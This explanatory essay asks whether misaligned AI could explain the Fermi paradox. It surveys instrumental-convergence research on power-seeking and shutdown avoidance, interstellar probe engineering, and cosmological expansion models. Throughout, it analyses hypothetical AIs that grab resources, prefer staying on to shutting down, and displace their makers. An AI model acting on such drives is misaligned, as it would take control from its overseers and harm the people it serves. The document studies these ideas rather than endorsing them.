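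The second AI has far less to gain than the first. The Sun's resources raise its chance of success from 99.9% to 99.9999%, and the rest of the Galaxy adds less than 0.0001 percentage points. But because nothing else matters to it, even that gain is worth having, and it would use a whole galaxy for guards, lookouts and spare parts. It therefore behaves in almost the same way as the first AI, even though their goals are very different.

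The two AIs differ in how easily a risk would deter them. A distant copy might develop other goals and return as an enemy, or the expansion might attract somebody else's attention. Suppose settling the Galaxy brings a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing the paperclip. The second AI would stop at the Sun, because the new risk is ten times the total risk it had left to remove. The first AI would carry on. A goal of perfect safety therefore leads to unlimited expansion only if expansion is extremely safe.

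### Goals that would keep an AI at home

Limiting the number of paperclips may not prevent this. Bostrom considers an AI whose goal is to make just 32. After making them, it could use more resources to count them again and again. Each check adds less value than the one before but always adds some, so the AI continues unless something else would score higher. The limit works better if the AI accepts a good enough chance of success, such as 99%. A plan to settle the Galaxy would also meet that standard, but the AI would have no reason to prefer it. A goal that penalizes effort also works if the penalty outweighs another tiny gain in certainty.

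Even an impatient AI could have reason to expand to other stars. Suppose it could send a thousand-tonne iron probe to the nearest star at a tenth of light speed, which takes 43 years. The probe and its copies then spend a century turning as much iron as the Earth contains into paperclips. They make about 2 × 10¹⁸ times as many as the AI could have made from the probe itself. The voyage is worthwhile unless the AI discounts the future by more than about 25% a year. Discounting also wouldn't cause a successful expansion to gradually stop. As Bostrom points out, it reduces the present value of the resources needed for a future probe as much as the present value of what the probe would collect.

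An AI has less reason to seek control of everything in reach if its goal is urgent or has a deadline. An AI that cares only about the next ten years has no use for a star it can't reach in that time, though it might still consume much of its own planetary system. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow gives the example of an AI whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. That AI would only delay the milk by gathering resources or redesigning itself.

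An AI that cares only about its home planet might still expand, because it could use outside material to build defences and to run computers that plan for the planet. Bostrom thinks this would be reason enough, because each further probe takes so few resources. The case is weaker than for an AI that values paperclips wherever they are, because a star thousands of light-years away can supply little to a planet at home. The main reason to take such a star would be to keep it from enemies.

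A dislike of side effects can stop an AI from expanding, depending on which changes it dislikes. An AI that objects to changes it causes itself has a direct reason to leave other stars alone, but one that wants the universe to change as little as possible, whatever the cause, has a reason to go everywhere and prevent changes. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions two simpler goals that would limit an AI's growth, to use as few resources as possible and to be as unintelligent as possible. An AI that could satisfy itself by altering its own reward might also lose interest in the outside world.

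Some goals would therefore keep an AI at home, and more are easy to invent. It is less clear how common such goals would be, and several researchers have tried to answer that question mathematically.

### What the theorems assume

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, model an agent in a universe divided into regions. At each step the agent chooses an action in every region. Some actions need resources and others produce them. The agent scores each region at the end, and its utility is the sum of those scores. It is indifferent to a region if that region's score is the same whatever happens there.

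An agent may have reason to gather resources even in such a region if doing so yields at least as much as it uses, as solar panels eventually generate as much energy as it took to make them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that adding this to a plan that otherwise gathers nothing in the region never makes the plan worse, as long as it uses only resources that the plan leaves spare. It makes the outcome better if the extra resources allow a useful action somewhere else. By the same reasoning, an agent in this model trades only while trade brings it more than force would. This conflicts with earlier arguments that intelligent machines would become ethical because cooperation benefits them.

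The result follows directly from the assumptions. The agent can predict exactly what each action will do and always finds the best plan. Regions affect one another only through the agent's resources, and only the final state counts, however long it takes to reach. These assumptions fit an AI surveying lifeless star systems fairly well, but they are less realistic for an AI surrounded by people who can resist it in ways it can't predict.

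Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, asked what an agent would do if we didn't know its goal. Their agent moves between a finite number of states, and a reward function gives each state a number. An optimal policy is a way of acting that collects the largest total reward, where γ is the factor by which rewards lose value with each step of delay. The power of a state s is roughly how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

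POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the total reward that an optimal policy collects from s onwards, R(s) is the reward for s, and E is the average over reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the agent's current state, which it can't change. The factor in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose every reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down can only stay shut down, so that state has a power of 1/2, the average reward. If an agent can either stay where it is or move to one other state and remain there, its current state has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two random rewards.

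The main theorem holds for any range of rewards. It compares two actions across every possible way of shuffling a reward function's numbers among the states. If the options that follow the first action include a copy of the options that follow the second, and the agent can't reach either set by another route, the first action is optimal for at least as many of the shuffled functions as the second. Shutting down leaves only one option, so staying on is optimal for most of the shuffled functions. If there are 99 other places where a patient agent could remain for ever, and no two rewards are equal, shutting down is best in only one case in a hundred.

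This result applies to agents that act perfectly in a small world they fully understand. Turner and colleagues left extending it to the behaviour that real systems learn for later work, and they only conjectured that far-sighted agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. In the doctoral thesis *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner also showed that the best action is not always the one that brings more power. In one example, an action leading to a power of 3/4 was optimal with probability 1/3, while an action leading to a power of 2/3 was optimal with probability 2/3.

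The philosopher David Thorstad gives a more awkward example in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can enter but never leave, where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. In that case, designers could make an AI safe by offering it Dreamland. If a sensible AI would instead regard all those states as much the same, counting states is a poor way to predict its behaviour.

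The same doubt applies to space. The Galaxy's hundred billion stars give an agent more options only if it has a use for more than one of them. The paperclip maker does, and so does the AI guarding a single paperclip, but that is because of their goals, not the number of states the Galaxy has.

### Drawing a goal at random

Gallow imagines a superintelligence called Sia whose desires we choose at random. Sia can care about anything, including its own actions, so it might prefer to continue its work on pi rather than stop to take the Earth apart. In a one-off choice between two actions, random desires are as likely to favour one as the other.

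Some patterns appear when there are more choices. Suppose Sia is offered a different prize each day for a hundred days, and the game ends when it takes one. The chance that the first prize is the one it wants most is 1 in 100, so it will probably wait. Gallow finds that Sia tends to keep its later choices open, preserve its desires and prefer actions with more predictable results. None of these is a general tendency to survive or gather resources. For example, if Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette for the chance to face the same choice again, it is more likely to play, because playing can lead to more choices.

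Gallow also separates what would be useful to have from what is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help with many goals, but few people try to become one, because it takes a lot of effort and the chance of success is small. The difference between useful and worth pursuing might be much smaller for an AI that could settle a galaxy by building a single probe. Gallow would reply that this assumes something about the AI's desires, since a drawback is just something that an agent doesn't want.

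Whether an AI with randomly chosen desires would probably seek control depends a lot on how the desires are chosen. Gallow gives every possible way the world could be its own random score, and nearly all the resulting desires have no pattern. A wish for as many paperclips as possible would be extraordinarily rare among them. *Instrumental convergence*, an article on GreaterWrong, is about goals that have a short description, and more matter and energy would help with many of those. Nobody has shown that these are the right goals to count, but they seem more like the goals somebody would deliberately give a machine.

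Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a view between the two sides. In the paper's model, an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of probabilities for the possible outcomes. An agent with random goals is more likely to choose one position over another if the first offers everything the second does and more. If the first position widens the range in every direction, as extra energy might, the agent is practically certain to choose it and would accept some risk to get it.

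Most real choices involve trade-offs. Suppose that there are ten possible outcomes, and that one position lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other nine equally likely. A second position lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1 in 4 and leaves the rest at 1 in 12 each. An agent that likes every outcome but one will take the first position, because it can then avoid the bad one for certain. An agent that likes only one outcome will take the second, because its chance of getting that outcome is 1 in 4 instead of 1 in 9. Which position gives more power therefore depends at least partly on the agent's goals.

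The problem mostly disappears when an agent could have nearly absolute power, because almost any agent would want to be able to bring about whatever outcome it liked. Tarsney therefore thinks instrumental convergence may predict little about AIs in a world full of rivals but more about an AI with a good chance of total control. An AI that has displaced its makers and faces a lifeless Galaxy is much closer to the second case.

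### The goals that training produces

Real AIs get their goals from training, so the share of possible goals that lead to expansion may be a poor guide to how real AIs behave. Thorstad would rather help an old woman across the street than rob her. If we swap the values of those two outcomes, we get an agent that would rather rob her, and we can get many more such agents by considering other crimes. That doesn't mean Thorstad could easily have been one of them, and an AI that has learned about morality from good training data might not have come close to being one either.

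Thorstad gives examples of training going wrong. One agent, rewarded for seeing as few dry tomato plants as possible, learned to put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys, then began collecting the keys and ignoring the chests. He thinks more capable systems with much broader training would be less likely to make such mistakes. When he asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, it refused to give everybody tumours to speed up the research. This is weak evidence, because an answer to a hypothetical question may not match what a system would do with real power.

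Thorstad also distinguishes between wanting some power and wanting enough to disempower humanity permanently. Most people want money but wouldn't rob a bank, because they care about other things as well. The AI explanation requires an AI to turn on its makers, and one with similar scruples might never do so. But those scruples would do little to stop it from spreading, because settling a lifeless star system would displace nobody. Even a well-behaved AI might settle one, perhaps because its makers had asked it to.

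The goals would also vary between civilisations. All our evidence about training comes from a few decades of work by one species, and another species might use different methods or want its machines to do different things. It is therefore unlikely that every AI would try to expand, but not every AI has to. If a thousand civilisations built self-improving AI, and one AI in a hundred had both the ability to spread between stars and a goal that led it to do so, about ten would have set out.

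## How far and how fast machines could spread

Whether any of those ten AIs could have reached us depends on what interstellar travel requires. A ship carrying a whole industry would be far too heavy, so most studies assume self-replicating probes like Tipler's, which are fairly small and build their factories from local material.

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out in the 1940s how a machine could build a complete copy of itself. The machine uses its instructions in two ways. It first follows them to build a new body, then copies them without interpreting them and puts the copy inside. Because the instructions are copied separately, they don't have to include a plan of themselves, which would have to include another plan, and so on forever. Living cells use DNA in the same two ways, so self-replication is clearly possible in nature.

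Leonard Ornstein noted in a 1982 letter to *Physics Today* that replacing Hart's settlers with machines avoided the cost of supporting human travellers and their fragility. It also made the number of stars much less of a problem, because machines could copy themselves. If every probe makes two more, the 37th generation has more than 100 billion members, about one for each star in the Galaxy. *Eternity in six hours* describes a 500-tonne replicator, designed by Robert Freitas in 1980, that would take 500 years to copy itself. Copying for 37 generations would then take less than 20,000 years, far less time than the probes would spend travelling.

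Nobody has built a self-replicating probe. Olivia Borgue and Andreas Hein have designed one around near-term technology that would copy about 70% of its own mass and carry the rest from home, including microchips and solar cells. Such probes couldn't spread across the Galaxy, because the copying would stop when the microchips ran out. An AI that could improve itself without help could probably find a way to make the remaining parts, but it is very uncertain how small the resulting machine could be.

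### The energy to launch one probe

*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (Ivliev, 2026) considers a 10 kg probe. At 1% of the speed of light, its kinetic energy, ½mv², is 4.5 × 10¹³ joules, which a one-gigawatt power station generates in about 12.5 hours. At 10% of the speed of light, the energy is a hundred times greater, 4.5 × 10¹⁵ joules, or 52 days of the station's output. The slower probe would take about ten million years to cross the Galaxy, and the faster one about a million.

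These figures leave out losses at launch and the energy needed to stop, and 10 kg may be too light. Freitas's 500-tonne replicator would have 2.25 × 10²⁰ joules of kinetic energy at a tenth of light speed, roughly a third of the energy humanity uses in a year. A civilisation confined to one planet could hardly launch many of those. But the Sun gives off that much energy in less than a millionth of a second, so a civilisation that could collect a good part of a star's light could easily supply it.

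### Taking Mercury apart

In *Eternity in six hours* (2013), Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg worked out how to collect that light and what it could power. They assumed that engineers will eventually be able to copy anything that happens in nature, and that machines can take over any task people can do. Their plan is for humans, but it would work just as well for an AI.

Armstrong and Sandberg's plan begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. The panels power machines that mine the planet, throw the material into space and turn it into thin mirrors, which orbit the Sun and focus its light on generators. The generators send power back to Mercury, which speeds up the mining. They assume that the system turns a third of the sunlight it catches into useful power, a tenth of this power goes into lifting material, half the planet's material is suitable for mirrors, and each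 batch takes five years to process and put in place.

On those assumptions, the first square kilometre of panels lifts enough material in five years for about 700 square kilometres of mirrors. After six rounds of growth at that rate, the mirrors would surround the Sun. In the full calculation, Mercury is gone after 31 years, with most of the digging in the last four. Some of the engineering, such as cooling the planet's core while the machines take it apart, may be much harder than assumed. But if each round took a thousand years instead of five, the job would still take only about 6,000 years.

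A rocket that launches itself wastes a lot of energy accelerating its own fuel. Armstrong and Sandberg instead assume fixed launchers, such as long magnetic guns, that transfer half of their input energy to the probe. The probe then needs fuel only to stop.

Stopping is much harder, because the mass at launch grows exponentially:

m₀ = m₁ × exp[(c / w) × artanh(v / c)]

Here m₀ is the mass at launch, m₁ is the mass that arrives, v is the speed the probe must lose, w is the effective speed of the rocket's exhaust and c is the speed of light. The replicator is assumed to weigh 30 grams. This is a guess based partly on acorns, which can grow into oaks even though the smallest weigh about a gram. With nuclear fission, where w is about 4% of light speed, the probe would have to weigh 31 tonnes at launch to stop from half the speed of light, and 32 million tonnes to stop from 80%. Stopping from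 80% would take about 14 tonnes with fusion and about 200 grams with antimatter.

Dust can also destroy a probe. At 99% of light speed, a grain of about a billionth of a gram hits with the energy of a grenade. The number of probes needed for one to get through is exp(dAρ), where d is the distance, A is the area the probe presents to the dust, and ρ is the number of dangerous grains per unit of volume. Armstrong and Sandberg allow 40 probes per galaxy at 99% of light speed and two at lower speeds.

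The table shows how long the mirrors would have to collect sunlight to send probes to every galaxy in reach.

| Rocket used for stopping | Speed | Mass at launch | Galaxies in reach | Time to collect the energy | Time with a 500-tonne replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% of light | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% of light | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
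| Antimatter | 99% of light | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

The launch masses are for the 30-gram replicator. Even for the heavy replicator, collecting the energy takes far less time than the voyages, which last millions or billions of years. Faster probes can reach more galaxies because the accelerating expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies permanently out of range. An AI that wanted as much matter as possible would therefore have a reason to hurry.

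In Hart's scheme, ships hop from star to star. Armstrong and Sandberg's probes fly straight to their target galaxies, where each one dismantles another planet and launches probes at all the stars around it. Two or three generations of probes could reach every star.

Armstrong and Sandberg consider the dust and rocket efficiency the weakest parts of the design. By their formula, ten times as much dangerous dust would raise the number of probes needed for each of the farthest galaxies from about 30 to about 700 trillion. But a galaxy 300 million light-years away would still need only two or three, so thicker dust would shorten the range of the fastest probes but still let them reach other galaxies.

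The same calculation in reverse gives the number of galaxies from which probes could have reached us by now. If the probes left two billion years ago at half the speed of light, they could have come from any of 2.6 million galaxies. If they left five billion years ago at 99% of the speed of light, the number rises to 388 million. A late filter might therefore have to stop civilisations in millions of other galaxies as well as in our own.

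### Slow settlers and dangerous machines

Sagan and Newman, who attacked Tipler's argument in *The Solipsist Approach to Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1983), thought that he and Hart had both made expansion too fast. Their earlier model, which Drake (1985) summarises, compared colonisation to the diffusion of a gas, whose molecules move quickly but in every direction. A single probe that jumped 5 light-years in a random direction every 200 years would typically need about 80 billion years to get 100,000 light-years from home, whereas one that always moved outwards would need 4 million. A growing population spreads much faster than a single probe because some of its members are always at the edge. But if settlers leave only when their world is crowded, the edge still moves slowly.

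This slows settlement but doesn't resolve the paradox. According to Universe Today's *Beyond "Fermi's Paradox" XV*, Sagan and Newman's own estimate of the time needed to explore the Galaxy was no longer than the Galaxy's age, so if explorers haven't reached us, the first ones must have started fairly recently. Machines that want resources would also have a reason to expand without crowding. *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (Olson, 2014) treats this kind of expansion as a huge engineering project in which the machines head outwards from the beginning to get those resources.

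Sagan and Newman's other objection was that a wise civilisation would never build self-replicating probes because they are too dangerous. A copying error might remove every limit on the probes' numbers, and they could then turn the Galaxy's matter, including the planet they came from, into more probes.

Tipler had already accepted that copying errors were a danger, and he proposed designing the machines so that a faulty copy wouldn't work at all, as Wiley (2011) recounts in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*. Wiley also compares the risk to cancer. Visiting every star takes about 100 billion replications, while a human body goes through about 100,000 times as many cell divisions in a lifetime, and many people never get cancer. The comparison is loose, since a probe that builds factories has more ways to go wrong than a cell does, but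 it suggests that good error checking could greatly reduce the danger, especially if somebody designs it on purpose.

Even if the danger is real, it does little to explain an empty Galaxy. If 999 civilisations in 1,000 are too wise to build replicators but one isn't, the Galaxy still fills with machines, either obedient or runaway, and we see neither. The makers' caution matters even less if an AI has already displaced them. The AI might have its own reason for caution, because a copy with altered goals could become a rival. But it could check every copy against the original, or send probes directly to distant targets so that errors had few generations to build up. Crossing the Galaxy in steps of 5 light-years takes about 20,000 generations, while Armstrong and Sandberg's plan needs two or three.

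Predators might also keep the probes' numbers down. Sagan and Newman imagined machines built to hunt replicators, and Chyba and Hand proposed in 2005 that mutation might produce the hunters by accident. Wiley replies that hunters would have to catch the probes at the edge, which are always moving away at full speed, and that a hunter that multiplies must stop for fuel and material as often as the probes do. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026) reports that a 2019 study by Duncan Forgan found that predators generally make little difference to the number of probes.

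### Empty pockets

Landis (1998), in *The Fermi Paradox*, proposed that colonisation might be patchy. Suppose that ships can reach only nearby stars, and that each new colony either founds more colonies or never does. If few of them do, the expansion soon stops and covers only a small cluster of stars. If enough of them do, it continues indefinitely, but it has to go round the colonies that don't expand and may leave empty regions behind them. Physicists call this percolation, after the way water seeps through porous rock. The outcome changes abruptly at a threshold. On a cubic grid where every star has six neighbours, endless expansion becomes possible once about 31% of colonies go on to found more.

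*Invasion percolation solves Fermi Paradox but challenges SETI projects* (2018) presents a more general model in which colonisation is slow and leaves large voids. If Earth is in one of these voids, a civilisation could span the Galaxy while searches near the Sun found nothing.

Wiley thinks that percolation depends on unnatural assumptions. A colony that loses interest in travel has to stay uninterested for ever, which is the difficulty Hart raised about the contemplative inhabitants of Vega III. The limit on range is also more plausible for crewed ships than for machines. A dormant probe that can survive a flight of 10 light-years at a tenth of light speed might survive one of 100 light-years by staying dormant for another 900 years, and it could then fly past colonies that had stopped expanding. Settlers on different worlds may come to want different things, but nearly all copies of an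 AI that preserves its goals would presumably keep expanding, which would put them far above the 31% threshold. Kipping adds that some newer models leave voids partly because some planets make poor homes, which should matter less to a machine than to an organism.

Percolation therefore explains the absence of biological settlers better than the absence of AI. It could still explain why a small number of expansions never reached us, particularly expansions by machines with a short range.

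### Probes that never arrive

Many probes would fail on the way, and others would land somewhere useless or break down before making a copy. These losses stop an expansion only if each successful probe leads, on average, to no more than one other successful probe. If nine probes in ten fail, each survivor has to launch more than ten for the expansion to continue. If each launches a hundred, the number of working probes still grows tenfold with every generation. Accelerating a hundred 10 kg probes to a tenth of light speed takes about as much energy as one power station produces in fourteen years.

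A danger that destroyed nearly every probe could stop machines from spreading, especially if it were the same everywhere. Drake discusses the possibility that space contains unknown particles about a centimetre across. A probe travelling at a tenth of light speed would hit a one-gram pebble with the energy of about 100 tonnes of TNT. But studies of meteors have found no sign of such particles in the inner solar system.

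Wiley estimated how many self-replicating probes should be in our solar system if nothing stops them from spreading. He took the number of societies that have ever existed in the Galaxy, counting colonies separately, to be between 100,000 and 10 billion. He assumed that at least a tenth of them send out probes, that each of these launches between one and ten missions, and that each mission reaches at least 1% of the stars. Multiplying these values gives between 100 and 100 billion probes. The lower figure uses cautious values for everything except the number of societies, which may be the most doubtful. If intelligent life is extremely rare, the expected number of probes could be close to zero.

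### Kipping's model

In 2026, Kipping, an astronomer at Columbia University, published a very simple model of how much of the universe machines should have taken over by now if they can travel between galaxies. The model covers anything that spreads by itself and prevents new observers from arising where it goes, whether machines, organisms or something nobody has thought of.

The model has three inputs. The spawn rate, λ, is the rate at which each galaxy produces new expanders. The front speed, u, is how fast an expansion front moves relative to the galaxies around it. The start time is the earliest point after the Big Bang at which an expander can appear. A galaxy becomes full when an expander arises there or a front arrives from elsewhere, and it stays full. The share of galaxies that are full is

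f = 1 − exp(−X)

X is the average number of separate expanders that would have claimed a galaxy by now if they ignored one another. When independent events happen X times on average, the chance that none happens is exp(−X), so f is the chance that at least one expander has claimed the galaxy.

One part of X is λT, the average number of expanders that arise in the galaxy itself during the T billion years since the start time. The other part counts arrivals. A front that has travelled for t billion years could have come from anywhere within a distance ut, which is a sphere of volume (4π/3)(ut)³. Multiplying that volume by n, the number of galaxies per unit of volume, gives the number of galaxies it could have come from. Multiplying by λ gives the rate at which they launched fronts. Adding this up over all travel times from zero to T gives, for a universe that doesn't expand,

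X = λT + (π/3) n λ u³ T⁴

The second term usually dominates. It grows with the cube of the speed because the spheres are three-dimensional, so doubling the speed multiplies the term by eight. It grows with the fourth power of the time because a longer wait gives each sphere more time to expand and allows more expanders to appear.

For example, let n be 0.01 galaxies per cubic megaparsec, where a megaparsec is 3.26 million light-years. Let λ be 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ per galaxy per billion years, and let T be 9.3 billion years, so that the start time is about 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang. A speed of 0.1c is 30.7 megaparsecs per billion years. λT is then only about one in a million, and the second term is

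(π/3) × 0.01 × (1.1 × 10⁻⁷) × 30.7³ × 9.3⁴ ≈ 0.25

This makes f about 22%. Counting galaxies gives the same answer. A front that set out at the start time would have passed about 975,000 galaxies by now. Fronts that set out later have passed fewer, and the average over all departure times is a quarter of that, or 244,000. Each of those galaxies had about a one-in-a-million chance of launching an expander, and multiplying the two numbers again gives about 0.25.

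With the same inputs, the full model gives 50%, which corresponds to an X of 0.69. The difference comes from the expansion of the universe. The static formula uses today's distances between galaxies, but when the universe was 4.5 billion years old, galaxies were about 2.4 times closer together. A front moving at a tenth of light speed therefore passed many more of them in its first billion years than it would now. By today, a front launched at the start time has reached galaxies about 1.5 times as far away as the static formula implies, in a volume more than three times as large. The increase is smaller for fronts launched later, so overall X rises by a factor of about 2.8.

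Williams (2026) reports in *David Kipping Has a New Take on the Existence of Advanced Life* that Kipping has also described cosmic expansion as a kind of friction that holds the fronts back. The two descriptions are consistent because the fronts do worse than they would if galaxies had stayed as close together as they once were, but better than if galaxies had always been as far apart as they are now. To keep up their speed, the machines would also need to refuel or launch new probes along the way, because a coasting probe gradually slows down relative to the galaxies it passes.

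### One galaxy in a million

The table shows how few galaxies need to have launched an expander for the universe to be half full today.

| Front speed | Start time after the Big Bang | Galaxies that launched an expander | Equivalent in stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1c | 7.3 billion years | 1 in 240,000 | 1 in 24 quadrillion |
| 0.1c | 4.5 billion years | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 quadrillion |
| Close to c | 4.5 billion years | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 quintillion |

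The earlier start time equals the age of the Earth, assuming that rocky planets could form almost immediately and that evolution takes as long elsewhere as it did here. Kipping bases the later one on Kepler-444, a star about 11 billion years old with five planets smaller than Earth. Its age suggests that such planets existed by the time the universe was 2.8 billion years old, and adding the age of the Earth gives 7.3 billion years.

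A half-full universe would leave plenty of room for us, but X only has to be ten times as large for f to reach 99.9% instead of 50%. At a tenth of light speed with the earlier start, one galaxy in 100,000 would have to produce an expander, instead of one in a million. Kipping also considers what our own existence implies about the spawn rate, which depends on how one reasons about being an observer.

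On these numbers, a late filter would have to stop almost every civilisation to explain the paradox. If the average galaxy has produced a thousand technological civilisations, only one in a billion of them would need to have launched an expander for the universe to be half full, at a tenth of light speed with the earlier start. This assumes that travel between galaxies is practical. If something reliably prevents it, the filter only has to account for civilisations in the Milky Way. The model also makes the crude assumption that the spawn rate is constant from the start time to the present. If nearly all expanders appeared in the last billion years or so, the universe would be much emptier.

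### Olson's model

Olson had already made a very similar calculation, using the mathematics of bubbles in a phase transition. When water boils, steam bubbles appear at scattered points, then grow and merge until no liquid remains. Olson treated expanders like these bubbles. His model is more detailed than Kipping's and, unlike the grabby aliens model that Hanson and others published in 2021, doesn't assume that evolution has to pass a series of hard steps.

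In Olson's model, new expanders appear in proportion to the number of Earth-like planets between 4.5 and 6 billion years old, so hardly any appear until the universe is about 7.5 billion years old. In his main example, probes travel at half the speed of light, and the first to reach a region take 100 million years to put its matter to use. New expanders currently appear at a rate of one per billion years in each cube of unclaimed space about 4.6 billion light-years on a side. With these values, the universe is about 88% full today.

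At Kipping's galaxy density, that rate is one new expander per billion years for every 29 million galaxies. With the same rate and speed and the later start time, Kipping's model would give a universe about 99% full. The two models therefore agree fairly well. Olson's figure is presumably lower because his expanders are rarer at first and take time to use what they reach.

In both models, the share of space that expanders fill depends on their spawn rate multiplied by the cube of their speed, so expanders that move a tenth as fast fill the same share if they appear a thousand times as often. In one of Olson's examples, slow expanders travel at only 1% of light speed but are 100,000 times as common as those in his main example. On their own, they would take over nearly as much of the universe as the expanders in the main example.

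Olson's replicators are a more ambitious technology than Armstrong and Sandberg's probes. They cross billions of light-years at a steady speed, collecting gas on the way for fuel and to build more of themselves. Much of his model would have to change if such replicators were impossible. If they are possible, he thinks expansion takes very little to start, since one probe with the right instructions is enough. He mentions a runaway self-improving AI as one way expansion could start by accident.

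Civilisations that stay at home make almost no difference to the result, because they occupy too little space to get in anyone's way.

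## The objection that such an AI would be visible

The Fermi paradox is that we see nothing spreading between the stars, whether civilisations or their machines. If AIs had destroyed most civilisations and then spread between the stars themselves, we should see their machines throughout the sky.

Such AIs would make the paradox worse. Suppose that a thousand civilisations have reached our stage and that only 1% of them would ever choose to settle other stars, which gives about ten expanders. War would only reduce that number. But if one in ten of the other 990 civilisations accidentally builds an AI that destroys it and spreads to other stars, the expected number of expanders rises to about 109, which makes the silence much harder to explain.

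### Disasters that are not filters

Katja Grace's *Light cone eating AI explosions are not filters* (2010) distinguishes a disaster that kills an AI's makers or ruins what they value from a filter, which prevents anything from their planet from expanding visibly into space. Superintelligent AI could be such a disaster without being a filter, since it would presumably be better than humans at colonising the stars. Grace thought the same of a repressive state, or a slow loss of good values, that ruined most of what people care about but didn't stop space colonisation.

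Grace also excluded disasters that are too big, such as one that destroys space itself throughout the observable universe, because we wouldn't be here if one had stopped an earlier civilisation.

Hanson (2010), in *Beware future filters*, pointed out that if even a tenth of the filter's twenty or more factors of ten still lie ahead, our chance of starting an expansion is below 1%. He then considered which familiar dangers could be responsible. He credited Grace with the point that a powerful unfriendly AI could not be, because "we'd see the paperclips out there". He also ruled out fast-spreading grey goo (tiny machines that turn everything into copies of themselves), but not a slow-spreading kind.

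That left slow grey goo, engineered pandemics, sudden extreme climate change, nuclear war, hostile aliens and a totalitarian government that ends growth. Hanson thought each was unlikely to finish off a species. He concluded that either the whole filter is in our past or some danger, listed or not, is far worse than it seems. He thought the filter was more likely in our past, perhaps at the origin of life.

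An AI that killed its makers and then shut down might cause only a delay, because another intelligent species could evolve on the same planet. Hanson's *Two Types of Future Filters* allows 1.5 billion years for this. To prevent a successor civilisation permanently, the AI would have to sterilise the planet or guard it for a very long time. But a machine that can keep itself running for a billion years has already solved much of the problem of crossing the Galaxy, so the lack of any visible activity would have to be explained by its goals rather than its abilities.

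### Lewis and Armstrong

Gregory Lewis took up Hanson's point in *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* (2012), where UFAI means unfriendly AI. He argued that if civilisations like ours were common and such AIs usually destroyed them, we should either see the AIs spreading or not be here, because one of them would have used our planet for something else.

In the discussion below Lewis's post, one participant wrote that everyone at the Singularity Institute, a group devoted to the danger from AI, had always thought that unfriendly AI made the puzzle worse. Another asked whether anybody had ever seriously claimed the opposite, and argued that blaming AI only replaces the implausible assumption that every biological civilisation stays at home with the equally uniform assumption that every robotic one does. Somebody then found examples of the claim in an article by the futurist George Dvorsky and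 an entry in Wikipedia's list of proposed solutions.

Stuart Armstrong argued in *The Great Filter is early, or AI is hard* (2014) that a civilisation with AI could easily colonise the universe, so the filter must act before AI. If AI is easy to build, we could have built it already or be about to, so the filter must be behind us.

A reader objected that "easily" needs more proof here than it would elsewhere. A Great Filter means something surprising is true, so we should take seriously even unlikely mistakes, such as having misunderstood astrophysics. Another reader suggested a third possibility, that species die on the verge of building AI. But that gives the filter very little time. If a civilisation at our stage were fifty years from AI, a danger that left only one in a million surviving would have to destroy half of the remaining civilisations every two and a half years. Someone also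 replied that species would probably develop technologies in different orders, so a weapon that came just before AI for one might come long after it for another.

### Which combination the silence counts against

How much we can learn about AI from the empty sky depends on how many civilisations reach our stage and how often one of them produces an AI that spreads. The table shows the chance of an empty sky for each combination. "Many" means a thousand other civilisations, near enough and early enough for us to have seen any expansion from them. "Few" means an expected number of 0.1. "Often" means that one civilisation in ten produces such an AI. For simplicity, we assume that the makers never expand.

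| | AI often spreads | AI practically never spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Few reach our stage (early filter) | 99% | 100% |
| Many reach our stage (any filter is late) | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | Almost 100% |

The silence is strong evidence against one cell, in which civilisations are common and their AIs often spread, but it barely distinguishes between the other three. The bottom right cell also covers several explanations, since AI might be too hard to build, it might not spread, or something else might destroy civilisations first.

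According to Lewis, the more confident people are that the filter lies ahead, the less confident they should be that AI is the main danger, if they expect AI to spread. Those who are confident that such an AI is the main danger should think that most of the filter is behind us. For example, if one civilisation in ten produces a spreading AI, an empty sky is less likely than not once there are more than about seven other civilisations at our stage.

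Which belief a person should change depends on how firmly they held each one before considering the evidence from the sky. The next table uses the chances above and assumes the two beliefs were initially independent.

| Starting point | Confidence that many reach our stage | Confidence that AI often spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Undecided about both | 50% falls to 33% | 50% falls to 33% |
| Fairly sure that civilisations are common | 90% falls to 82% | 50% falls to 9% |
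| Fairly sure that AI spreads | 50% falls to 9% | 90% falls to 82% |

These figures favour a late filter, because they assume that something also stops a thousand species that build AI from spreading themselves. Suppose there is only a 1 in 10 chance that anything could stop them. The person who began undecided would then become 95% confident that few civilisations reach our stage, but their confidence that AI often spreads would barely change, at 48%. So anyone who finds late filters implausible in general should learn a lot about life from the empty sky, but very little about AI.

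Grace extends this argument in *SIA says AI is no big threat*. If our future includes an AI that takes over much of the reachable universe, then we are about to pass the whole filter, and we must be the first in roughly our past light cone to get this far. All the filter's strength would then have to be in the steps we have already taken. But a strong filter is some evidence that every step is difficult, including those ahead, so Grace counts it as evidence against a coming AI explosion. She also has a separate argument from SIA that strengthens the case.

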